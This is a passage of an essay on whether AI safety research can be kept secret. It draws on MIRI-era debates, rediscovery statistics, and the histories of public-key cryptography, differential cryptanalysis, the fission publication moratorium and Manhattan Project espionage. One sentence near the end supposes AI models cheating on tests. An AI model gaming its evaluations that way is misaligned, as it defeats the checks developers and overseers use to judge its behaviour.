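# Can AI safety research be kept secret?

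## What secret safety research would mean, and why some want it

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One part of it, alignment research, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Most people in the field publish their results, as other scientists do. For more than a decade, though, a minority has held that some results should stay with the group that found them, because a method that makes AI safer may also help someone build more powerful AI. They worry about information hazards, risks that arise from the spread of true information. Their opponents reply that such secrets do not last, and that research done in secret is more likely to go wrong.

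### The Singularity Institute and its critics

An early version of the dispute concerned the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed trying to design an AI that could be proven to stay friendly toward humans even as it changed. Bill Hibbard's paper *Open Source AI*, from 2007 or later, argued that anyone should be free to read the design of an advanced AI. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had been giving away the source code of his visualization software since 1989.

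Hibbard's main argument was that openness lets everyone else watch the people who design and pay for a superhuman AI. Those people act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and the stakes strongly tempt them to serve themselves. He also doubted that anyone would ever produce the proof. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Hibbard thought an AI's good intentions were worth nothing unless it could carry them out there. If someone did produce a proof, mathematicians would still need to read it, since proposed proofs often contain errors.

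Hibbard accepted that humanity had arguably gained from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought them a poor analogy for AI. An elite that uses such weapons destroys wealth and loses legitimacy, whereas an elite that uses a superhuman AI selfishly becomes stronger. That is a good reason to fear secretive elites, but it barely addresses the risk that a careless or malicious stranger will download a published design. To limit that risk, Hibbard relied on well-meaning builders staying ahead and on AI progress being slow enough for governments to react.

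In 2013 the argument moved to LessWrong, a web forum with close ties to the institute. Joshua Fox, who wrote part of his critique with Kaj Sotala, described the institute's plan as developing a perfect theory of friendly AI and then building the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Fox saw no reason to expect a handful of theorists to get there first, because a team willing to use imperfect shortcuts would overtake them. If someone else was going to build the first AGI, he argued, the institute should not hide safety mechanisms from the people who would need them.

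Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded a good deal. He wrote that the institute's design probably would not have a lead, and that he wanted to offer its safety work to the leading AGI researchers. On secrecy, he said only that the institute had to decide case by case. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish one particular result. The institute would make low-risk questions public. It was also open about its aims. In December 2011, Muehlhauser's *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* had pointed readers to a strategic plan on its website. But he wanted to keep the option of withholding technical work.

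The founding of OpenAI brought the question to a larger audience. An essay titled *Should AI Be Open?*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, discussed an interview in which Sam Altman said he expected his company's AI to surpass human intelligence but to be "open source and useable by everyone". The essay warned about what a "Dr. Evil" or a careless "Dr. Amoral" would do with such an AI. In response, Hibbard (2016) asked in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* how anyone would know that a "Dr. Good" working in secret really was good.

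In 2018, MIRI became the first prominent AI research group to abandon the practice of publishing all its findings, Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Under its new "nondisclosed by default" policy, results stay internal unless someone decides to release them. Openness still has advocates. In July 2026, the investor David Siegel argued in Fortune (2026) that a generation of engineers learned their trade from open software, and that almost no one learns from a locked-down system.

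### Two reasons for secrecy

The institute's own reason was that safety results can be dual-use, meaning that the same finding can be used to protect and to harm. According to Fox and Sotala, people at the institute believed that safety can't be added to a finished AGI, so a safety researcher has to settle basic questions about how the system works. A less careful builder could learn from the answers how to make an AGI, and would save a lot of effort. The hazard therefore depends on the kind of safety research. A theory of how to design a mind from the ground up reveals far more about building an AGI than a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

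Recent papers describe a different harm from the same source. An AI that reliably does what its developers intend will do so for bad developers too. *Position* (2026), whose main title is *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, gives censorship as an example. It still opposes halting alignment research, arguing that faulty alignment already hurts people and will hurt more as AI systems act with less supervision. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of the problem as an open empirical question, with an answer that may vary by alignment technique. It proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risk. This is much less restrictive than secrecy, though an author who took the assessment seriously would sometimes decide not to publish.

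The other reason is that secrets help a leading developer stay ahead, which gives it time to stop and work on safety. Suppose company A leads company B by 12 months. Three of those months come from A's chips and experienced staff, and nine come from training methods that B does not know. A plans to pause for eight months to work on safety. If the methods stay secret, A finishes with four months to spare. If B gets the methods on the first day of the pause, A's lead drops to three months, and A will still have five months of safety work left when B catches up.

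The difference matters because safety plans depend on the length of the lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by the political will and time they assume. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months and hurries to hand the work over to AI systems, possibly in a "janky" way. Company A's leak shortens its lead from the bottom of Plan B's range to near the bottom of Plan C's.

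*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether a lead improves safety, using a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, general AI research advances the capability frontier, while safety research extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely. Danger arises when the frontier moves beyond that range. Much safety research consists of testing existing AI systems or using them as tools. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, and competition also draws staff away from safety. The paper argues against racing, and a company could keep secrets without racing. But a company that raced to get its lead has already lost some safety research, and the lead helps only if the company then slows down.

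The two reasons for secrecy also justify hiding different things. If the worry is dual-use results, the safety research itself has to stay secret. The argument about keeping a lead mostly supports hiding methods that make AI more capable, and a company could act on it while publishing all its safety work. The two arguments support hiding the same result only when it both improves safety and makes AI more capable.

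### What one can hide, and from whom

"Keeping research secret" covers at least four cases. The simplest case is hiding an idea, for instance that a certain change in training makes a model more honest. An idea may fit in a sentence, and other people can find it on their own, which is called independent discovery.

Practical know-how is harder to pass on, even on purpose. Documents do not fully convey the tacit part, which people gain by practice and teach in person. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) pointed out that others often cannot reproduce a neural network's results from a research paper, because the settings are difficult to tune and computers differ. She therefore considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code.

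The important object here is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without understanding how it was made. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Other developers guard theirs, but a customer can still collect a model's answers and train a second model on them. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of the model's abilities without copying its weights.

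Finally, a developer may want to hide that a project exists at all. Hibbard expected early human-level AI systems to be hard to hide, because they would need computing resources that few institutions have and would have to interact with the world to learn. Writers who take secret projects more seriously grant that huge data centres are visible from space, but argue that a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it serves customers or runs AIs that do research. They add that AI staff, unlike human staff, cannot go home and tell others about the project.

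Research can be kept secret from the public, rival companies, foreign states, or the people who oversee the work, such as regulators, a board or outside auditors. These groups differ greatly in their ability to find out what is hidden. A newspaper reader has almost none, a rival can hire away an engineer, and a foreign intelligence service can do that and also break into computers. Overseers have legal powers in some cases and in others depend entirely on what the developer chooses to show them. Hibbard gave the example of Volkswagen, where trade secrecy toward rivals also kept regulators from seeing that the emissions software did not do what the company claimed.

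Selective disclosure means releasing information to only some of these audiences, in limited detail, or after a delay. Krakovna gave the example that a developer could publish the code that specifies an AI system's goal but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then judge the goal without being able to build the system.

### Secrets that others can check

Ryan Carey later asked on LessWrong whether governments or industry had been better at keeping really powerful technological secrets. Oliver Habryka, a member of the forum's team, answered that governments had the advantage, mainly because they can threaten people with prison, while a company can usually only sue. He would not go much above 80% confidence because he had no hard data. The participants struggled to name any powerful technological secret besides nuclear weapons, the standard example since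 the Manhattan Project.

Habryka distinguishes strategic secrets, which concern one's own plans, from external secrets, which are facts about the world. Strategic secrets are easy to bluff about because an opponent has few ways to find out what someone is thinking, and a true report does little damage among several false ones. External secrets are harder to lie about convincingly because anyone who hears a false version can test it, especially when the test is easy. Habryka imagined a spy plane with a maximum altitude of 10 km, whose owner spreads false reports of 5, 8 and 15 km. The enemy may be unable to tell what the true maximum is. If the secret is instead the key to an encrypted file, an enemy with five candidate keys can easily try them all.

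Most results of safety research are external secrets, so a rival who hears a rumour that a training method works can test it by training a small model. Claims about how the largest models behave cost much more to check. Publishing false papers as decoys would be a poor defence for a safety group in any case, since they would also mislead the researchers it hopes to help.

Krakovna drew a similar line between technical and strategic information, and reported the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that openness about strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, is probably good in both the short and the long run, while openness about technical results is good at first but may later speed up a race. Habryka's point makes this awkward, because the information Bostrom would most like to see published is also what a developer can hide most easily.

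Habryka also claimed that a group of more than about 100 people probably cannot keep digital information secret, whatever it does. Carey called that a strong claim, and it rested on Habryka's general picture of computer security. Another participant described a secret shared by very few people. A friend's grandfather had a way of making unusually smooth ball bearings, which he told to two employees, one of them his son-in-law. She suspected there are many such cases. If she is right, the historical record makes secrets look harder to keep than they are, because well-kept secrets leave little trace and historians mostly study the ones that got out.

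### The argument that secrecy cannot work

The case against secret safety research is easier to judge as a series of steps.

1. A safety result is worth hiding only if outsiders could use it to do harm or to catch up.
2. Outsiders who could use it have a motive to look for it, by their own research or by theft.
3. Every kind of secret has a way out. Others rediscover ideas, engineers take know-how to new jobs, thieves copy weights, and insiders reveal that a project exists.
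4. At least one of these routes usually takes less time than the secret needs to do any good.
5. The measures that slow them down, such as smaller teams and no outside review, harm the research or its oversight.
6. So secrecy usually ends too early or costs more safety than it buys.

Defenders of secrecy can dispute the second step. One of them suggested on LessWrong that a secret is safer when few people work on the problem, because nobody else is likely to find the answer soon. A critic wondered how often a neglected field produces a dangerous breakthrough. The defence was plausible for friendliness theory in 2013, when almost nobody outside the institute worked on it, but has become less plausible as the field has grown.

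The argument depends mostly on steps four and five, and both are matters of fact. Step four depends on the secret lifetime, which is the time from a discovery until people outside the permitted circle have it, by whatever route. That time partly depends on the leak rate, the chance per person per year that someone inside discloses the secret, on purpose or by accident. Even a low leak rate adds up quickly across a group. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, and they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks that year is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With ten people it is about 90%.

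Secrecy is feasible only if it passes three tests. First, the secret must last as long as the reason for keeping it requires. Company A needed eight months, but a dual-use result may need to stay hidden until a defence exists, which could take years. Second, the research must stay good while fewer people read it, which was Hibbard's point about errors in proofs. Third, secrecy must not shut out people with a right to know, above all those who oversee the work and those who would bear the harm if it failed. A developer can do well on one test at the expense of another. If it tells no regulator, lets in no outside reviewer and keeps the team to ten people, its secret may last for years, but nobody else could tell whether the safety work was any good.

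## Science: rediscovery, and what silence reveals

A team that tells no one about a discovery can still lose the secret, because other people can study the same facts and may find the same thing. The speed of light, for example, is the same whether it is measured in Moscow or Chicago, and a valid proof is valid for every mathematician.

*Creativity in Science* (Simonton, 2004) retells an informal experiment by the psychologist Herbert Simon. Over separate lunches, Simon described some data to eight colleagues who were good at applied mathematics. The data followed an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small values, and he asked each colleague for one smooth function that would fit the whole range. Five of the eight suggested one within minutes. Without knowing it, they had arrived at Max Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body, which had earned Planck a Nobel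 Prize.

They did have help from Simon, who had picked out the relevant data and put the problem in a form that a mathematician could work on over lunch. Planck and his contemporaries had to do both for themselves. Much of the work in a discovery is finding out what to ask, and a group can reveal that question even if it keeps its answer secret.

### How often people find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Familiar examples of these "multiples" include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray).

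The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so a discovery with only one discoverer is the case that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many results unpublished, which others later rediscovered. In the early 1770s, Cavendish established how the force between electric charges weakens with distance, about twelve years before Charles Coulomb published the law. In 1781 he found how current depends on voltage, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it.

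Merton's claim is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that someone else would have made the discovery eventually. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a description of the claim as "apparently incorrigible". Merton qualified the claim himself. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. So nobody knew how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders cut the number far enough, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable" in that period. This caveat matters more for secrecy than the main claim does, because a group that hides a result needs to know how long others will take to find it.

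Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned the idea into a probability model in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. If the average number of hands per apple is μ, the chance that exactly k hands reach a given apple follows the Poisson distribution, μ^k · exp(−μ) / k!. Here μ = 1, so about 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two and 61 get three.

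In total, 264 apples get two or more hands. By coincidence, Merton's collection also held 264 multiples. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four, compared with 184, 61 and 15 in the model. The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted the same distribution to larger collections and got a mean of about 0.8. If the model is right, someone who makes a discovery has a 37% chance that nobody else ever makes it with a mean of 1, and a 45% chance with a mean of 0.8. But nobody can count the discoveries that were never made, and models that fit the known multiples equally well give different estimates of how many there are.

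Price's model also underestimates how many multiples have many discoverers. It predicts fewer than one with six or more, but Merton's data has eleven. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same pattern at a larger scale. It examined 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020 and grouped those that displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work without the old. The group sizes had a long tail that a Poisson distribution does not produce, as did Merton's data, Simonton's 1,434 multiples and 880 cases from protein research.

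Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but their method can't show this, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. One of their examples of independent discovery, Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA, is also a poor one, because James Watson and Francis Crick had seen Franklin's data before they built their model. The long tail is better supported, since it appears in four data sets. It suggests that far more people pursue some ideas than others, so a single average rate of rediscovery would be misleading.

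### Measured rates

Lists of famous discoveries made independently by several people can't show how often this happens, because they leave out everything that only one person found. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, gathers studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the typical respondent was halfway through their current project, the chance of being beaten on any one project is about 2.5%. At that rate, a scientist who does 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once, which is consistent with the 63% in the survey.

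Rediscovery can be counted more cleanly in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit each finished model in a shared database, usually in confidence until they publish. Using these deposits, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that for 2.9% of proteins, two teams had worked on the same one without knowing it. The figure for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents that could have led to one.

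Clancy uses the 2–3% figure to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if its first discoverer dropped it. If the chance stays the same, 54–67% of such ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years if a project takes one year, and 74–82% if it takes two. Most ordinary results would therefore stay secret for a long time, which counts against the claim that rediscovery makes secrecy fail in general.

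However, few people would hide an ordinary result. Hill and Stein found that more teams pursued the proteins that looked most important in advance, and the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If someone has a 10% chance of finding an important idea each year, as Clancy supposes for illustration, only 12% of such ideas stay unfound after 20 years. He thinks the ideas most likely to stay unfound are those whose importance nobody sees in advance. A safety group can keep a result like that secret more easily, but it loses much of this protection once outsiders learn that the subject matters.

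### From a rate to a lifetime

Suppose that others rediscover a result at a constant rate r per year. If we divide t years into n short intervals, the chance of rediscovery in each is about rt/n. The result stays secret only if no one rediscovers it in any interval, which has probability (1 − rt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). This is also the share of Price's apples that no hand reaches when the mean number of hands per apple is rt.

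If r = 1/4, others take four years on average to rediscover a result. The half-life is 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8 years, since that is when exp(−t/4) equals one half. The table compares this with lower rates.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Half-life | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (typical paper) | 28 years | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| 0.10 (important paper, illustrative) | 6.9 years | 90% | 61% | 14% |
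| 0.25 (heavily studied problem, illustrative) | 2.8 years | 78% | 29% | 0.7% |

(Clancy's 12% differs from the 14% in the table because he treats 10% as the chance within each year rather than as a continuous rate.)

Whether a secret's lifetime is too short depends on the reason for secrecy. Even at r = 1/4, Company A, the developer that wanted to pause for eight months, has an 85% chance of keeping a method secret for that long. If its lead depends on five such methods, it has a 43% chance of keeping all five, though losing one would remove only part of the lead. A group that needs to hide a dual-use result for ten years, until someone has built a defence, has only an 8% chance of succeeding. Other dangers add to the risk of rediscovery. If ten insiders each leak at a rate of 1% a year, the total rate rises from 0.25 to 0.35 and the half-life falls to two years.

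### Where a constant rate fails

The formula holds only if r is the same for every secret and in every year. Suppose a group has many secrets, and others rediscover half of them at a rate of 0.49 a year and half at 0.01. The average is still 1/4, so the formula predicts that 8% survive ten years. In fact about 46% would, almost all of them from the half with the lower rate. The group might conclude that it was good at keeping secrets, when most of those it kept had survived because hardly anyone else was looking for them.

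The rate of rediscovery also changes over time. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the history of branching processes, the mathematics of whether a family name dies out. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Cournot worked it out in the 1840s. Although later researchers could have read the answer in a library, Francis Galton and Henry Watson found it again in the 1870s, R. A. Fisher in 1922, and four more groups between 1929 and 1944. Some of those four groups took up the problem because electron multipliers, polymers and nuclear chain reactions had given new people a reason to study it.

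A growing field can have the same effect. If r starts at 0.025 and doubles every two years as researchers arrive, a secret has an 11% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 78% if r stays at 0.025. The two cases look almost the same for the first two years, which is the danger for anyone who relies on the old defence that few people work on AI safety.

When nobody else is looking for an answer, r is close to zero, however easy the answer is to find. Clancy cites two natural experiments. In the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. The two sides' papers also grew further apart in topic each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subjects that Americans barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on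 a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before a Soviet colleague helped him. A research group working on questions nobody else is studying may therefore keep its results to itself for decades without taking any precautions.

Most measured rates of rediscovery come from open science, which might bias them downward, because researchers stop looking for a result once someone publishes it but keep looking if it stays secret. The one available measurement suggests that the bias is small. When the US patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months instead of when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5–15%.

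Finally, those who rediscover a secret may decide to keep it too. This happened in cryptography, where two government secrets from the same decade lasted for very different lengths of time.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first needed a safe way to share a key. Public-key cryptography removes that need because the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a different key that unlocks it.

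James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In a secret report of January 1970 he showed that what he called "non-secret encryption" was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to do it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it that evening. He used the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In January 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

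Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in November 1976, along with a key agreement method that is essentially Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT then looked for a practical way to lock messages and found one very close to Cocks's. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977. The general idea had stayed secret for almost seven years, Cocks's method for less than four and Williamson's for less than three.

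GCHQ did not confirm until December 1997 that its staff had been first. The agency had kept the mathematics secret for a few years but its own role in discovering it secret for nearly 28, as one would expect from Habryka's distinction between external and strategic secrets. Ellis had given Diffie a hint years earlier, telling him "You did more with it than we did", according to *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), an essay by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin.

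The dates also show how much it helps to know the right question. Ellis's problem went unsolved inside GCHQ for almost four years, but Cocks solved it in an evening once he heard it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed months after Diffie and Hellman published a description of the kind of function to look for. Their paper didn't provide such a function, but it greatly sped up others' search for one.

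### Differential cryptanalysis

The second secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers. An attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the encrypted versions differ. If the cipher is weak, some of these differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use this pattern to work out parts of the key.

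IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. In August 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then in Israel, publicly presented differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. Don Coppersmith, a member of the DES design team, disclosed in 1994 that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built DES to resist it. The National Security Agency (NSA) knew about it too. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its design criteria secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

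The secret had therefore lasted at least 16 years, and longer if one counts from the NSA's own discovery, whose date is not public. When IBM's team rediscovered the attack, the NSA persuaded the company to keep quiet. That worked because there was only one rediscoverer, a large company with the prospect of a government contract. Academics were less cooperative when the NSA tried to restrain university research on cryptography. A study group recommended that authors submit papers to the agency, which could ask them to leave things out but could not require it. Bellovin judges that this arrangement failed to stop or even slow research.

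### Why one secret lasted so much longer

| Secret | Found in secret | Published by others | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Encryption based on prime factors | November 1973 | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | August 1990 | 16 years or more |

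Some of the difference could be luck. If others would have found Cocks's method at a rate of only 1/16 a year, there was a 21% chance that they would find it as soon as they did. But luck is a poor explanation for a secret lasting 16 years, since a secret with a rediscovery rate of 1/4 a year lasts that long less than 2% of the time.

The better explanation is the number of people working on each problem. Anyone who thought about computer networks could see that strangers would need to exchange keys, and could state the problem without access to anything secret. Besides Diffie and Hellman, Ralph Merkle was working on it as a student at Berkeley. Few people outside the agencies and IBM broke ciphers for a living in the 1970s. The obvious target for outsiders was DES, which its designers had already hardened, so an outsider who tried the right idea on it may have seen few encouraging results.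 By the late 1980s, academic cryptography had its own conferences and weaker public ciphers to practise on.

AI safety results could resemble either case. If every developer sees its models cheat on tests, many teams will look for a fix, and a company that finds one should expect others to do so within a few years. A theorem in a framework that only one group uses could stay secret as long as differential cryptanalysis did. IBM's secrecy gave DES users protection without an explanation, but it left designers of other ciphers not knowing what to defend against. A safety group that kept its results secret would have to face the same problem.

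Around 1990, Bellovin invented an attack on the system that translates internet names into addresses. He chose not to publish his paper on it and shared it only with trusted colleagues and an emergency response team. Attackers eventually used the method. Bellovin did not know whether someone had passed the paper on, stolen it or rediscovered the attack, and the same uncertainty applies to many measured secret lifetimes. He then published the paper, and concluded that his delay had mainly held back the development of countermeasures.

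### Physicists try to stop publishing

The best-known attempt to withhold basic science concerned nuclear fission. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published evidence that neutrons can split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause at least one more, a chain reaction would follow, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists might hold back their results on neutrons from fission.

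Within weeks, three teams had found the neutrons. Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published in March. At Columbia University, Szilard and Walter Zinn got the same result, as did Enrico Fermi's group. Both Columbia teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. An ally of Szilard's then cabled Paris to ask Joliot's team to hold back its results too. In early April the team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported related work. On 22 April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but encouraging. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of nuclear explosives.

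The Columbia teams saw no point in waiting alone and let their papers appear. By the end of 1939, physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission. Szilard's plan needed the consent of everyone who could do the experiment, and by March 1939 laboratories in several countries, including Germany, could do it.

A narrower arrangement worked better. In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a review committee under the US National Research Council. Journal editors sent it manuscripts on fission, and it advised them which to hold. The system was voluntary, but journals removed one of the main reasons to refuse by recording when they received each paper, so that its authors could still claim priority after the war. The committee began too late to stop everything. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, to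 the dismay of British physicists.

A German physicist reached one of the withheld ideas within about two months. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton proposed that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium, which is hard to use in a bomb, into a new element that would split easily. The journal held his paper until 1946. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker sent a very similar proposal to the German army, but the German project did little with it.

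### The graphite measurement

Withholding a measurement of graphite may have mattered more. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite is cheap and heavy water was extremely scarce, so it mattered a great deal whether graphite would work. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured graphite's neutron absorption at Columbia and found it low enough to be promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi thought the request absurd and lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at the university, sided with Szilard.

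In early 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a corresponding measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. His sample probably contained impurities such as boron, which absorbs them strongly. The German project relied on heavy water, nearly all of it from one plant in Norway that saboteurs damaged in 1943. Although a physical constant is the same everywhere, a laboratory with an impure sample will measure it incorrectly. If the *Physical Review* had published Fermi's figure, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect his graphite.

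Withholding the graphite measurement may have kept Germany from building a reactor, but it probably did not prevent a German bomb. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed to the impurities in 1941, and army officials appear to have known that purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive. By 1942 they had also decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Still, secrecy did the most good in cases like this, where a rival had made a mistake and nobody corrected it. Withholding Turner's idea achieved less, because Weizsäcker could work it out by reasoning.

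### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. They reported it in the *Physical Review* and waited for a response from abroad, but none came. In early 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the air force, went through the foreign journals in the university library at Voronezh. He found almost nothing on fission, and the best-known names in the field no longer appeared. He concluded that the Americans and the British were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

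Flerov was right, but his evidence was somewhat weaker than the story usually suggests. Suppose he began with a 20% belief in a secret project. If there was one, he would expect silence with a probability of 95%. If there was none, he might expect it with a probability of only 10%, because about a hundred papers a year had recently appeared on the subject and they would not stop by accident. By Bayes' rule, his belief rises to 70%. But the war had also drawn many physicists into radar and other work. If that made the probability of silence 60% even without a secret project, his belief rises only to 28%.

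Silence reveals more when researchers had been publishing often. In a subject that averages two papers a year, a year without any happens about 14% of the time by chance, and few readers would notice. Outsiders can learn a good deal when a large company whose researchers publish every month drops one topic, but little when a small safety group that has never published much stops.

Flerov's letter was one of several influences on the Soviet decision to go ahead. Spies had been sending Moscow reports on the British project since 1941, and the Soviet government approved a small programme of its own only in September 1942. Bellovin probably goes too far in calling Flerov's observation arguably the crucial factor, and in writing that the missing papers revealed "the high-order bit", the most important single piece of information.

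The harm done by the moratorium also depends on what would have happened without it. If the Americans had kept publishing, Flerov would have read that fission research was thriving and had the results as well. He learned from the silence that someone thought the subject worth hiding. Breit's committee could have made that harder to notice by letting the famous physicists publish harmless papers on other topics. The moratorium kept some useful details from Germany for several years, but it gave the Soviet government a clue that it could confirm by other means. It was worth having, though it protected much less than its organisers hoped, because by 1940 anyone who read the journals already knew what to look for.

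## Engineering: what spies can take and what they cannot

By 1942 the fission physicists had government backing, and most of their secrets were now about engineering rather than facts of nature. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had to design the weapon and build factories to produce its explosive, plutonium or enriched uranium. A rival who learned how the Americans did this would still have to build the factories and the weapon. The project is a good case for measuring how much a stolen engineering secret helps a rival, because the design leaked early and historians have read many of the spies' reports.

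### Compartments

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, divided it into compartments so that people learned only what their own job required. Most of the staff could work this way. The reactor site at Hanford in Washington State employed 45,000 construction workers at its peak, and they could pour concrete without knowing what the buildings were for. According to a panel held at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, most of the thousands who took part in the project never knew the purpose of their work. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) adds that Groves considered the scientists crucial but saw their work as one component among many, which may help explain why he was reluctant to tell them about the whole project.

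The scientists thought they needed to discuss their work openly with one another. Edward Condon, a physicist in the leadership of the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, resigned in April 1943. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's early days, he told its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that compartments meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Oppenheimer stayed and got a compromise. The barriers between sites remained, but scientists inside Los Alamos could discuss the whole problem with one another. They needed those discussions in 1944, when they found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, and the laboratory had to drop one of its designs and reorganise around a much harder one.

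A spy at Los Alamos could learn most of what there was to know about the bomb. At least four people spied there. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were physicists, David Greenglass was an army machinist, and Oscar Seborer was an army technician who became publicly known as a spy only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000 by 1945, so roughly one in 750 was a spy. If each person independently had that chance of being a spy, a team of 100 would have an 88% chance of containing none, and a team of 3,000 would have a 2% chance. The true rate may be higher, given that the public took 74 years to learn about Seborer.

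Groves's security staff did not catch the spies during the war. A page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Groves said later that his staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on disloyalty. Officials recorded more than 1,500 leaks. Responsibility for catching spies was also split between the FBI and army intelligence, which distrusted each other.

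### What the spies passed on

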